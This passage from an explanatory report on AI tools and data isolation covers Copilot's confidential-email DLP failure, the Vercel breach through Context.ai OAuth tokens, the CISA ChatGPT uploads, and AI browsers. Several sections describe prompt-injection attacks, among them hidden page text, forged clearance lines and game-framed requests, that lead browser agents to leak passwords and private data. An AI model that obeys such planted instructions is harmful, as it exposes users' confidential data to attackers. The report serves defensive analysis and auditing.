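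Wilcom expects AI agents that screen questions and edit answers to become more common within three to five years, but warns against "blind automation" on national security systems because failures there would do too much harm. There is little official guidance on such agents, and neither of the June 2026 memoranda mentions using AI as a filter between networks.

The main objection is that the filter has to read the text it is judging, and that text may contain instructions to the filter. An ordinary program that checks ship reports will reject a latitude of 95 degrees whatever else the report says, but a language model might accept a line stating that the report has already been cleared for release. A spy could have written that line, or an AI agent on the high side could have copied it from a document without anyone noticing. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, prompt injections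 succeeded against all 13 models tested. A filter that catches nine in ten accidental leaks could therefore do much worse against deliberate ones.

An organisation could limit the damage by letting the filter block messages or refer them to a person, but never approve them. A misled filter would then release nothing that the guard's other checks and its human reviewers would have stopped. But the reviewers would still have to read all 10,000 reports. The filter saves them work only if they skip the other 9,891, and a report containing a successful prompt injection would be among those.

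## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails

Few companies can afford separate networks and guards for their sensitive documents. Most keep email, files and chats in one cloud service, and many now run an AI assistant there too. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had 15 million paid seats by early 2026. For several weeks that winter, its chat feature could summarise confidential emails even where customers had set up rules to prevent this.

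### How Copilot finds a document

An *identity tenant* is one organisation's set of accounts, permissions and policies within a cloud service. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer an employee's questions from the tenant's emails, files and chats. According to Microsoft's training material, the search and its index are limited to what that employee is authorised to access. Copilot can therefore use anything the employee can open, unless another rule forbids it. An outside application that an employee connects to their account inherits access in much the same way.

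In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reported for Fortune that security experts considered the risk of such a leak real because employees already have permission to see so much. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can read a library of board papers because somebody gave a project group access three years earlier. The analyst may never have noticed the papers, but can get a summary of them by asking Copilot about the latest quarter. The permissions are working as set, although somebody should have removed the group's access.

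### Labels and data loss prevention rules

Removing old permissions doesn't help when an employee needs a file that the company wants to keep from Copilot. A personnel manager, for example, has to be able to open the redundancy list. For such cases Microsoft offers a second control, which combines labels with rules. A *sensitivity label* is a mark, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a document or email. Labels can also encrypt the item, but many don't. A *data loss prevention* (DLP) rule sets out what software may do with items that have a given label, and an administrator can write one that bars Copilot from processing them.

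When the rule works, Copilot does not use the item's content but may still list the item and link to it. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* notes that titles stay searchable, so Copilot can find a document with "downsizing plan" in its title.

The rule depends on the label, so it does not protect a redundancy list that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control, planned for January 2027, that would keep unlabelled items out of answers from Cowork, an agent within Copilot. It would exclude only items that software had already classified as sensitive.

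Enforcement is also spread across many programs. Each application has to check whether a DLP rule exists and which labels it covers, according to *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025), from the specialist blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. On an seL4 machine, one small kernel enforces the policy for every program, whereas Microsoft has to get the check right in each application and for each kind of content. Microsoft added email late, between June and September 2025, according to a copy of its notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025).

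### Service advisory CW1226324

Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that the rule was failing, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* is less definite about the date, and says Microsoft may have released a faulty update that day.

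Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. According to the advisory's log, engineers had found a "code issue" and begun to deploy a fix within three hours. In the first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suggested this mild wording helped the problem go largely unnoticed. On 10 February Microsoft told customers that the fix was still spreading across its systems. The press reported the fault about a week later, and Microsoft confirmed it publicly. On 19 February Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach the last affected customers.

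The fault let Copilot Chat use emails labelled confidential in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders did not appear to be affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) noted that sent messages presumably included whole threads. If so, Copilot could have summarised text other people wrote.

Microsoft disclosed which folders were affected, the general cause and the progress of the fix. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft had not said by 19 February how many customers were affected. Microsoft also didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had left any organisation or crossed boundaries inside one.

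Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report, partly to establish whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change. If the fault was there when Microsoft first extended the rule to email, Copilot could have had access to some confidential messages since the summer of 2025.

### "Already authorized to see"

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because the emails were in the user's own folders and nobody has published evidence that Copilot showed them to anyone else.

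But the reply doesn't address the rule's purpose. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* describes DLP as the way to keep Copilot from processing "content that should not flow through AI interactions". Copilot always works with the user's permissions, so the rule only matters for content the user is already authorised to see. Microsoft could have given the same reply if the rule had failed in every folder and application.

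A company may have good reasons to keep a document from an AI assistant but not from the employee using it. It might have promised a client that no AI tool would process the client's papers, and that promise is broken if Copilot reads them, whoever sees the answer. An employee might also paste a summary into an email without realising that it came from a confidential message. The harm in early 2026 may well have been small, but the isolation still failed.

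Microsoft added that its "data protection policies remained intact". The rules were still in customers' settings, so an administrator who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

Ordinary encryption would not have reliably kept Copilot out of the emails. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot can use encrypted text only if the user has the right to copy it, but whoever encrypts an item always keeps that right. When Copilot worked for a user, it could therefore still use emails that the user had written and encrypted. A stricter method, Double Key Encryption, does keep Copilot out, because the company holds one of the two keys needed to read the item, but employees then can't use Copilot on those items at all.

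### Gaps between applications

Microsoft acknowledges in *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* that label behaviour "varies slightly" between applications. During the February incident, Willing quoted Microsoft's documentation, according to which content that a label excludes from Copilot in the Office applications remains available to Copilot elsewhere, including in Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting program) and Copilot Chat.

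This describes one optional setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, although Willing presented it as a description of labels in general. According to Microsoft's *New-Label*, the setting prevents Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending content to Microsoft for analysis. Administrators can turn it on only by typing commands, and the ordinary settings page does not show it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). An inspector who checked only that page would not know whether the setting was on.

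The documentation still described the gap in late 2026. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) announced a wider block from the middle of the year, but only within Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In October, Bertram still quoted the sentence about Teams and Copilot Chat as current. The gap may be smaller in practice than that sentence suggests, because in an older test by Practical 365, Copilot Chat could find documents with the setting but could not extract their content.

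The DLP rule is broader and covers Copilot Chat as well as the Office applications. A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation lists the rule's limits. It does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and it can't scan files uploaded directly into a prompt. Word, Excel and PowerPoint apply the rule when a file opens, so a label added later has no effect until someone reopens the file.

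Until mid-2026 the rule also did not cover files outside Microsoft's cloud storage, such as a labelled redundancy list on a laptop's own disk, although Copilot could use any file open in Word, wherever it was stored. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* that it would extend the rule to files stored anywhere. According to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026), the change was expected to reach customers by the end of June, but the June copy of the documentation still gave the old limit.

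A more serious gap concerned Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions for a group of people in a Teams channel. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation, administrators could not stop the agent from summarising files covered by a DLP rule. The agent also checked only whether the person asking had the right to copy the content, not whether the other members did. Those members could therefore read a summary of a document they had no permission to open, which is the outcome that Microsoft ruled out in its reply about the emails. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

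Bertram says that a label that encrypts a document without granting the right to copy blocks summaries everywhere. Microsoft's documentation lists an exception for its Edge browser, where Copilot can use such a document if it is open in the active tab, unless the company also applies DLP in Edge. A company that protected its redundancy list only with this kind of label could still expose it to Copilot when someone opens the list in Edge.

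Copilot can sometimes copy a source's label onto a new document. This is a limited version of how Microsoft's research system Fides works, where labels follow data through an agent. As of April 2026, Copilot did not recognise labels on Teams chats and meetings, so it could not copy them.

### EchoLeak

Copilot can also fail when outside content influences it. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider's email could have made Copilot leak information from the recipient's files and messages without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that no customers were affected.

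*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs disclosed three more flaws with a similar consequence. Microsoft has fixed all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers, but Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made".

Customers can now reduce this risk with a DLP rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) reports that the rule was still in preview and off by default in August 2026. The rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own and does not inspect the message, so an outside email that a colleague forwards would presumably count as internal. It also prevents Copilot from summarising messages from customers and suppliers, which many employees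 would want it to do.

### What customers could test

A customer could have caught the Sent Items failure without access to Microsoft's code. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros demonstrated such a test using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal email but could not disclose the content. The tenant used for the test already had the fix, so the fault did not appear. The blog noted that Sent Items is an obvious folder to check and questioned how Microsoft tests its software before release.

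A company with two restricted labels could check four mail folders from four applications with 32 such questions. An affected company that had done this every week would probably have found the problem by 28 January, six days before Microsoft's advisory.

The test needs a control, because Copilot may fail to mention an email for reasons unrelated to the rule. Practical 365 once blamed a label for hiding new documents from Copilot, when the index had not processed them yet. A tester can send a second, unlabelled email about another invented project. If Copilot can't find that one either, its failure to mention the labelled email is not evidence that the rule works.

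New rules also take time to start working. According to Microsoft's documentation, a change can take up to four hours to take effect in Copilot, but Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* that some took much longer. Someone who tests a new rule on the first afternoon may report a failure that will soon disappear.

When a DLP rule applies, Copilot usually tells the user that it left out some content because of the organisation's policy, and administrators can also receive alerts. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that since autumn 2026 a company can add its own link to the user's message. But if a fault causes an application to skip the rule, there will probably be no message or alert, so the failure will look the same as a day when nobody asked about anything confidential.

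Logs can help a company investigate afterwards. Microsoft's audit log records that Copilot carried out a search, but not the user's question or Copilot's answer. Administrators can retrieve both with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches, or through a separate activity report. If a company had kept these records, it could have searched the answers from January and February for text from its labelled emails. This would be slow, because a summary may share few words with the original. The audit log also omits some events, such as when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript.

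Only Microsoft could see the faulty code, when it entered the service and which tenants it affected. Customers had to rely on the advisory to learn that the fault might concern them, and if an update caused it, they could not have delayed or refused that update. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect at Amazon's AWS, told The Stack that in such a service "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Because customers don't see most code changes, they can't know when a test they passed last week is out of date.

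## Vercel and Context.ai: access through a connected account

Copilot is built into its customers' tenants. Employees can also connect AI tools from other companies to their work accounts, often without asking anyone. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through a tool an employee had connected this way.

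### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose a personnel manager wants an AI tool to turn her files into presentations. She could give the tool her Google password, but then it could do anything she can do in her account. With OAuth, Google issues the tool its own credential, called a *token*, which allows only the access she approves.

The tool first sends her browser to Google with a list of *scopes*, the kinds of access it requests, such as reading her files or sending email. Google signs her in and shows a consent screen. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, she approves each scope individually.

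Google then gives the tool two tokens. As Google explains to developers, the tool sends the *access token* with each request, and the token works only for the scopes she granted, so a token for her calendar won't open her contacts. It expires after an hour, according to Labnol's *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*. The *refresh token* lets the tool get new access tokens without her. The toolmaker keeps it on its own servers, so an agent can work on her files while she is asleep.

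According to Google's documentation, quoted in the forum post *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, a refresh token can stop working after six months without use, or after a password change if its scopes include Gmail, so Labnol isn't quite right to describe it as valid indefinitely unless the user revokes it. A tool in regular use never reaches the six-month limit. If the manager became suspicious and changed her password, she would cut off a tool that reads her Gmail but perhaps not one that reads only her files. To be sure, she would have to revoke the grant, or an administrator would have to block the tool.

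### How a grant moves the boundary

If the manager's redundancy list is among her files, anyone who steals the tool's tokens may be able to read it without her password or the code from her phone. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) gives the general principle that a resource is only as secure as everything that has control over it. The employer's security now also depends on the toolmaker's servers and staff laptops, which the employer can't inspect.

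Agents tend to need especially powerful grants. Arcade (2026), which sells a competing way to connect agents, notes that an agent's maker often can't predict which services a user will need, so it asks for many scopes in advance. The maker also stores refresh tokens centrally so that agents can run when users are away. A single break-in at the maker can then give an attacker access to accounts at many organisations.

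### What the two companies reported

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The consumer product let users have AI agents build presentations and spreadsheets and act in their other applications. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down.

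On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, Context.ai announced that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and file service. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appeared to permit.

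In its bulletin, Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. The attacker then read some customers' *environment variables*, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include passwords for databases or payment services, so the stolen values could give access to systems that had no connection to Context.ai. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen password keeps working until someone replaces it.

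The bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole Google account. A token normally gives access to particular services and does not let its holder sign in as the user. Email access might have been enough to obtain other credentials, but this is a guess.

Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first identified a "limited subset", and a wider search of its logs found a small number of additional accounts. The search also found compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies, Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, so the known harm was to confidentiality. It closed the incident on 16 October.

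Outside investigators have tried to explain how the intruder got into Context.ai. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) describes password-stealing malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee had looked for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock calls this the "likely" origin, largely because it had no other such infection on record for Context.ai. The inference is plausible, but Hudson Rock's records cover only the stolen data it has collected. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed, while Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* noted on 21 April that Context.ai had not said how the attackers got in.

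The attacker's identity is also uncertain. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million, but the group denied involvement. The AI tool mattered because its maker, Context.ai, held the token, and none of the published accounts suggests that the attacker used prompt injection or manipulated the company's model.

### Why the sensitive variables held

Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive". It said it stored these variables so that no one could read them, and that it had no evidence the attacker had accessed their values, in a statement quoted in The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*. The latest version of Vercel's bulletin still describes only non-sensitive variables as compromised.

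Trend Micro attributes the difference to encryption and reports that Vercel stored ordinary variables unencrypted. But Help Net Security quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that the company encrypts all variables in storage, and Vercel's bulletin says that the attacker "decrypted" ordinary variables. According to a Vercel training exercise, ordinary variables stay readable to anyone with access to the project. Encryption in storage would protect the values if someone stole a disk, but Vercel's system would still decrypt them for an account with permission to see them.

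Ordinary variables therefore had only a *permission boundary*, which fails once an attacker controls an account allowed to see them. With an *encryption boundary*, nobody can read the secret without the key, whatever their account's permissions.

Vercel's sensitive setting comes close to an encryption boundary. Once a customer has saved a value, Vercel supplies it only to the customer's software and will not show it to any user, including the person who entered it. But Vercel must still be able to decrypt the value for that software. Microsoft's Double Key Encryption is stricter and does not require the provider to be able to decrypt the data.

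Software that receives a password can reveal it by mistake, for instance by printing it in the log that Vercel keeps while preparing a program to run. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, Vercel hides such values in those logs only if they are at least 32 characters long. A shorter password could therefore appear in a log even though nobody can view it in the settings.

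At the time of the breach, customers had to turn on the sensitive setting for each variable. Vercel then made it the default for new ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported on 20 April. It has since replaced the setting with a choice between "Config", which members can read later, and "Secret", which they can't. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* also announced the end of a policy that had let a team require the sensitive setting for every new variable in live and preview versions of its software. A password saved as Config will be as readable as the ones the attacker took, so the protection again depends on somebody choosing the right label, as it does for documents in Copilot.

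### What Vercel could have known

Vercel could probably have found the grant. In its guide for administrators, Google describes a list of every outside app that has accessed the organisation's data, with each app's number of users and the scopes it requests. These details usually appear within 24 to 48 hours of a user's consent. Google also logs each authorisation, as described in its *OAuth log events*.

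Vercel could also have prevented the grant. By default, Google lets employees connect any outside app, and the app can request unrestricted access to their data. An administrator can block apps the company hasn't approved, or let them see only a user's name, email address and picture. The administrator can also specify which scopes an approved app may request. If an administrator restricts a service such as Drive, Google revokes the tokens of existing apps the company hasn't trusted.

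Vercel has not published its settings, but Context.ai's description of events suggests they were close to the default. Any company can check its own settings by trying to connect an unapproved app from a test account. If the connection succeeds, an employee could connect one too.

A supplier review would probably have missed Context.ai. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap", since a company reviews the suppliers it buys from and Vercel had not bought anything from Context.ai.

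Detecting the theft would have been much harder than finding the grant. Since Google (2019) began logging requests from connected apps, administrators have been able to see what those apps do. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* shows that each log entry lists the app, the operation and the user the app acted for. If an attacker uses a stolen token, the entry will still list the toolmaker's app and the employee. An administrator might notice an unusual number of requests, but an agent reading hundreds of files for a presentation could make a similar number. Trend Micro adds that many Google plans keep these logs for only six months, so the record of a long intrusion may be incomplete.

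Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* tell app makers to encrypt stored tokens and revoke those they no longer need, but a customer's administrator can't check from Google's console whether they do. According to Arcade, Context.ai had not disclosed as of April whether it had encrypted its tokens. Context.ai's product also relied on another company's service to act in users' applications, and its statement does not name that company.

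Vercel depended on Context.ai for a warning, and Context.ai had not identified the token theft in March. Shutting down a product's servers doesn't cancel tokens already copied. Context.ai could have revoked every token as a precaution, but this would have protected Vercel only if the attacker had not yet used the stolen one. Trend Micro dates the stolen token's first use to March, but neither Vercel's statement nor Context.ai's gives a date.

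There may have been other early signs. Hudson Rock says it had the Context.ai employee's stolen credentials more than a month before the disclosure. Trend Micro cites a Vercel customer whom OpenAI warned about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement. The customer said the key had existed only in Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach at that point.

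Vercel published the identifier of one Context.ai app so that other companies could check for it. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security found that Context.ai's browser extension contained a second grant, under a different identifier, that could read a user's Google Drive files. An administrator who searched only for the first identifier could have missed this grant and concluded that their company had no connection to Context.ai.

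### The Drift breach and narrower tokens

Attackers had used the same method on a larger scale in 2025, when they stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, told IT Brief UK that the thieves used the tokens to enter "hundreds of customer environments". Blasco sees the same pattern in the Drift and Vercel breaches and in another at the software company Gainsight. Both men sell security products, so they have an interest in presenting this as a trend, but the breaches are similar. Many of Drift's victims were business customers that had connected the tool deliberately, so blocking unapproved apps would not have protected them. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reported in October that a breach of OpenCode,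 an AI programming tool, may have exposed AI service keys belonging to 1.4% of its users. A toolmaker was again holding credentials for other companies' services, though these were keys rather than OAuth tokens.

Companies can reduce the damage from such thefts by giving tools less access for less time. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) describes a service that Vercel released in August 2026 to do this for agents. An agent requests a token when it needs one, and the token soon expires. On GitHub, where developers store code, a token can be limited to reading a single project. A thief who copied that token would get much less than the attacker got from an "Allow All" grant. But a thief who controlled the agent's software might be able to keep requesting new tokens.

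## AI browsers and the clipboard

Vercel's employee had to grant Context.ai access before the tool could reach company data. Many AI tools receive such data without anyone granting them access. An employee can paste text from a confidential document into a chatbot in another browser tab, or upload the whole file. The AI may also be built into the browser, where it reads the pages the employee opens and can click and type on websites the employee is logged in to. For example, a personnel manager might paste the redundancy list into ChatGPT to sort it by department, or a browser assistant might read the list from an open tab.

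### The CISA uploads

In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) retells a Politico report that relied on four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The documents were marked "for official use only" but were not classified.

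The department blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala asked for an exception soon after arriving in May and received one. The department's own chatbot, DHSChat, keeps employees' inputs within federal networks, while the public version of ChatGPT sends them to OpenAI, which may use them to improve its models.

Security sensors detected the uploads and raised several alerts in the first week of August alone, according to one official. Senior officials then assessed whether the uploads had done any harm, but their conclusions are not public.

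CISA told reporters that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". It also said he last used the tool in mid-July. Hansen, in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*, noted that this date conflicts with the reported August alerts. The sensors may have raised some alerts late, or one account may be wrong. The department's logs could probably settle this, but nobody has published them. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked CISA for the documents and the findings of the review, and asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. The deadline for a reply was 19 February, and none is publicly known.

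The block seems to have worked for the people it covered. Once Gottumukkala had an exception, the department depended on "controls" that it has not described and on sensors that reported files after they had left. No public evidence shows that anyone outside OpenAI saw the documents. Some later accounts make the incident sound worse. The *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) from Akamai, which sells browser security, lists "sensitive operational information" among the exposed material, whereas TechRepublic mentions only contracting documents.

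### How much employees paste

Most figures on pasting come from companies that sell products to control it. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) used data from hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies and found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data. An interaction can be a typed prompt or a copy and paste, and data counts as sensitive if the customer's rules classify it that way. By this measure, the average employee enters sensitive data into an AI tool once every three days.

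LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* found sensitive data in only 6.48% of AI conversations, mostly personal details such as names and email addresses. Conversations in its data average about five prompts, so each one gave LayerX more chances to find sensitive data, yet it still found much less. The two companies' definitions of "sensitive" probably explain most of the difference. Neither studied a random sample of employers, and both have an interest in finding a problem. Akamai has since bought LayerX.

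In earlier LayerX data, reported in eSecurity Planet's *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, people who pasted into AI tools averaged 6.8 pastes a day. Nearly 40% of uploaded files contained personal or payment card data.

Many of these conversations also take place in accounts that the employer can't see. LayerX counted 47% of workplace AI conversations in personal accounts. The telecoms company Verizon found that 67% of users on company devices reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The 67% may not be independent evidence, because Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes it to browser records from Keep Aware, another security company. LayerX reports that Verizon also analysed 858,440 alerts from data loss prevention software, and that source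 code was the most common type of data. If an employee pastes the redundancy list into a company ChatGPT account, an administrator may be able to find and delete the conversation later, but the employer usually can't do this with a personal account.

### How browsers keep websites apart

A browser often has a bank, a mailbox and a stranger's website open at the same time. When a person logs in to the mailbox, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to show that the person has logged in. Without further protection, a program on the stranger's page could use the browser to fetch the person's email.

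The *same-origin policy* prevents this. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme, host name, port number).

The scheme is the part of the address before the colon, such as http or https, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the computer at that address. The browser lets a program on one page read another page's data only if both pages have the same scheme, host and port. For example, a page at www.example.com and one at example.com have different origins, as do the http and https versions of the same page.

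The policy applies to programs in web pages. It doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab and pasting it into another, because the person has chosen to move the data. Pasting the redundancy list into ChatGPT therefore doesn't break any browser rule.

An AI agent in the browser works from the person's side of this boundary. It reads pages as the browser displays them and clicks and types as the person would, and the browser attaches the person's cookies to its requests. If the agent reads the redundancy list in one tab and then opens a stranger's page with a comment box, no program on that page can read the list, but the agent still has the names in its context and can type them into the box. The browser treats this as a person writing a comment. If the page contains a prompt injection asking for the names and the agent complies, the stranger gets data that the policy would have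 stopped the page's own code from reading.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their main test, a user first had the agent handle private information on one page, such as an airline booking, and then gave it an ordinary task on a second, public page where an attacker had planted instructions. They paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public page. They counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted into the second page.

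OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers had to run both products by hand and tried each pairing only three times, so the results for a single pairing are unreliable, but the totals are clear enough. The pages were mostly imitations, and the attacker knew what to ask for, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. Even so, the same-origin policy is supposed to block every such transfer.

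The agents did worst on pages imitating Google Forms, where Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs. The attacker controlled the whole form but only a post or comment on some of the other pages. Forms are also meant to collect information, so an agent may not treat a request for it as suspicious.

Data can also cross between pages without an attacker. In tests where one page displayed another inside a frame, the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. It copied private data from the inner page every time, though this was arguably what the user had requested. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the user visited two separate pages and neither contained planted instructions.

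### Disclosed weaknesses and repairs

Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, published the first widely noticed case in August 2025. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how they hid instructions in web page text that a person would not see. When the user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page, it followed the instructions and could fetch a one-time password from the user's email. Perplexity released a fix, but Brave retested the browser and found the fix incomplete. In October, LayerX described a related flaw in which a single click on a malicious link could make Comet leak data from connected services.

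In June 2026 LayerX disclosed a weakness in six products, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that it let an attacker get past the products' safety rules. A malicious page presented its request as part of a game, and the AI could then reveal passwords, login cookies and access tokens. Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that all six products leaked data and that most of the makers had not fixed the problem.

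LayerX had reported the weakness to the makers between October 2025 and January 2026. *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026), a Chinese trade report, describes their responses. OpenAI fixed Atlas, and Perplexity closed LayerX's report without making a change. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX found that the weakness remained. This account comes from LayerX, which sells protection against such attacks.

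Priyadarshini (2026) reported in July, in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, that researchers tested seven AI browsers and found that four could be tricked into handing over personal data. The other three may have better defences, or the trick may not have suited them.

AI browsers are also at risk from extensions, which are small programs that users add to a browser. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious extension could manipulate the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. Many extensions can already read the pages a user visits, and through the agent, a malicious one might also be able to act on them.

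All of these were demonstrations by researchers, but there is some evidence of real attempts. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites reports by Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks of prompt injections on live websites, though their presence doesn't show that any browser obeyed them.

### What the makers say

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had built an automated attacker to find new injections and was training Atlas's model to resist them. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that no browser agent is immune. About 1% of attacks in Anthropic's own test still succeeded against its best model at the time, which the company called a meaningful risk. Several months later, Wang and colleagues found high leak rates in both companies' models, but they used a different test, so the figures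 can't be compared directly.

Google has described a design for Chrome's agent that is closer to the same-origin policy. A component that does not see the content of web pages decides which sites a task needs. The agent may only read some of these sites, and may click and type on others. This should stop an injected instruction from sending the agent to an unrelated mailbox. It would help less if the task needed both the redundancy list and an outside website.

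### Blocking AI browsers

In December 2025 the research company Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers for now. Its analysts said that the default settings favour convenience over security, and that the AI sidebar may send the contents of open tabs to the maker's servers. They also worried about prompt injection, mistaken purchases, and employees using the agent to complete their compulsory security training.

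The European Parliament acted on a similar concern in February 2026, when its IT department turned off AI features such as writing assistants and summaries on the work devices it issues. The blocked features come preinstalled on ordinary phones and tablets. Some of them send data to outside servers for tasks the device could do itself, and the department had not yet established how much data they sent.

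The same is increasingly true of browsers. When Gartner gave its advice, a company could follow much of it by blocking a few downloads. But Ofonagoro's list of affected products includes Chrome and Edge, which many companies require their staff to use. So a company that wants no AI in its browsers now also has to turn off the AI features in Chrome and Edge and check after each update that they are still off.

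There is a reasonable case for allowing AI browsers. They can take over tedious work, such as copying figures between systems that have no other connection, and blocking them may push employees towards personal accounts and devices where nobody records what they do. LayerX, which sells an alternative to blocking, argues that blocking AI outright "is no longer realistic". Some evidence suggests that approved tools help. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports, using data from the security company Netskope, that employees had come to rely less on personal AI accounts. But incidents involving sensitive data more than doubled over the same year, to 223 a month at the average organisation, so moving people to managed accounts has not stopped them from sharing things they shouldn't.

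A sensible compromise for most employers is probably to allow an AI browser on public websites but keep it out of any session that can open confidential systems. Employers then have to enforce this limit with the controls below.

### What an auditor can check

**Blocked pasting** relies on data loss prevention software that also checks pasted and uploaded text. An auditor can test this by pasting an invented confidential paragraph into many AI services from an ordinary work laptop, using each browser on the machine. The test should cover many services because the median company in Cyberhaven's data uses 54 AI applications, and a rule may cover only the best known. The auditor should also try a paraphrase since, as Akamai notes, such software mostly looks for exact matches and known patterns, while people share fragments and summaries. Nothing on the laptop can stop an employee from retyping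 confidential text or photographing the screen.

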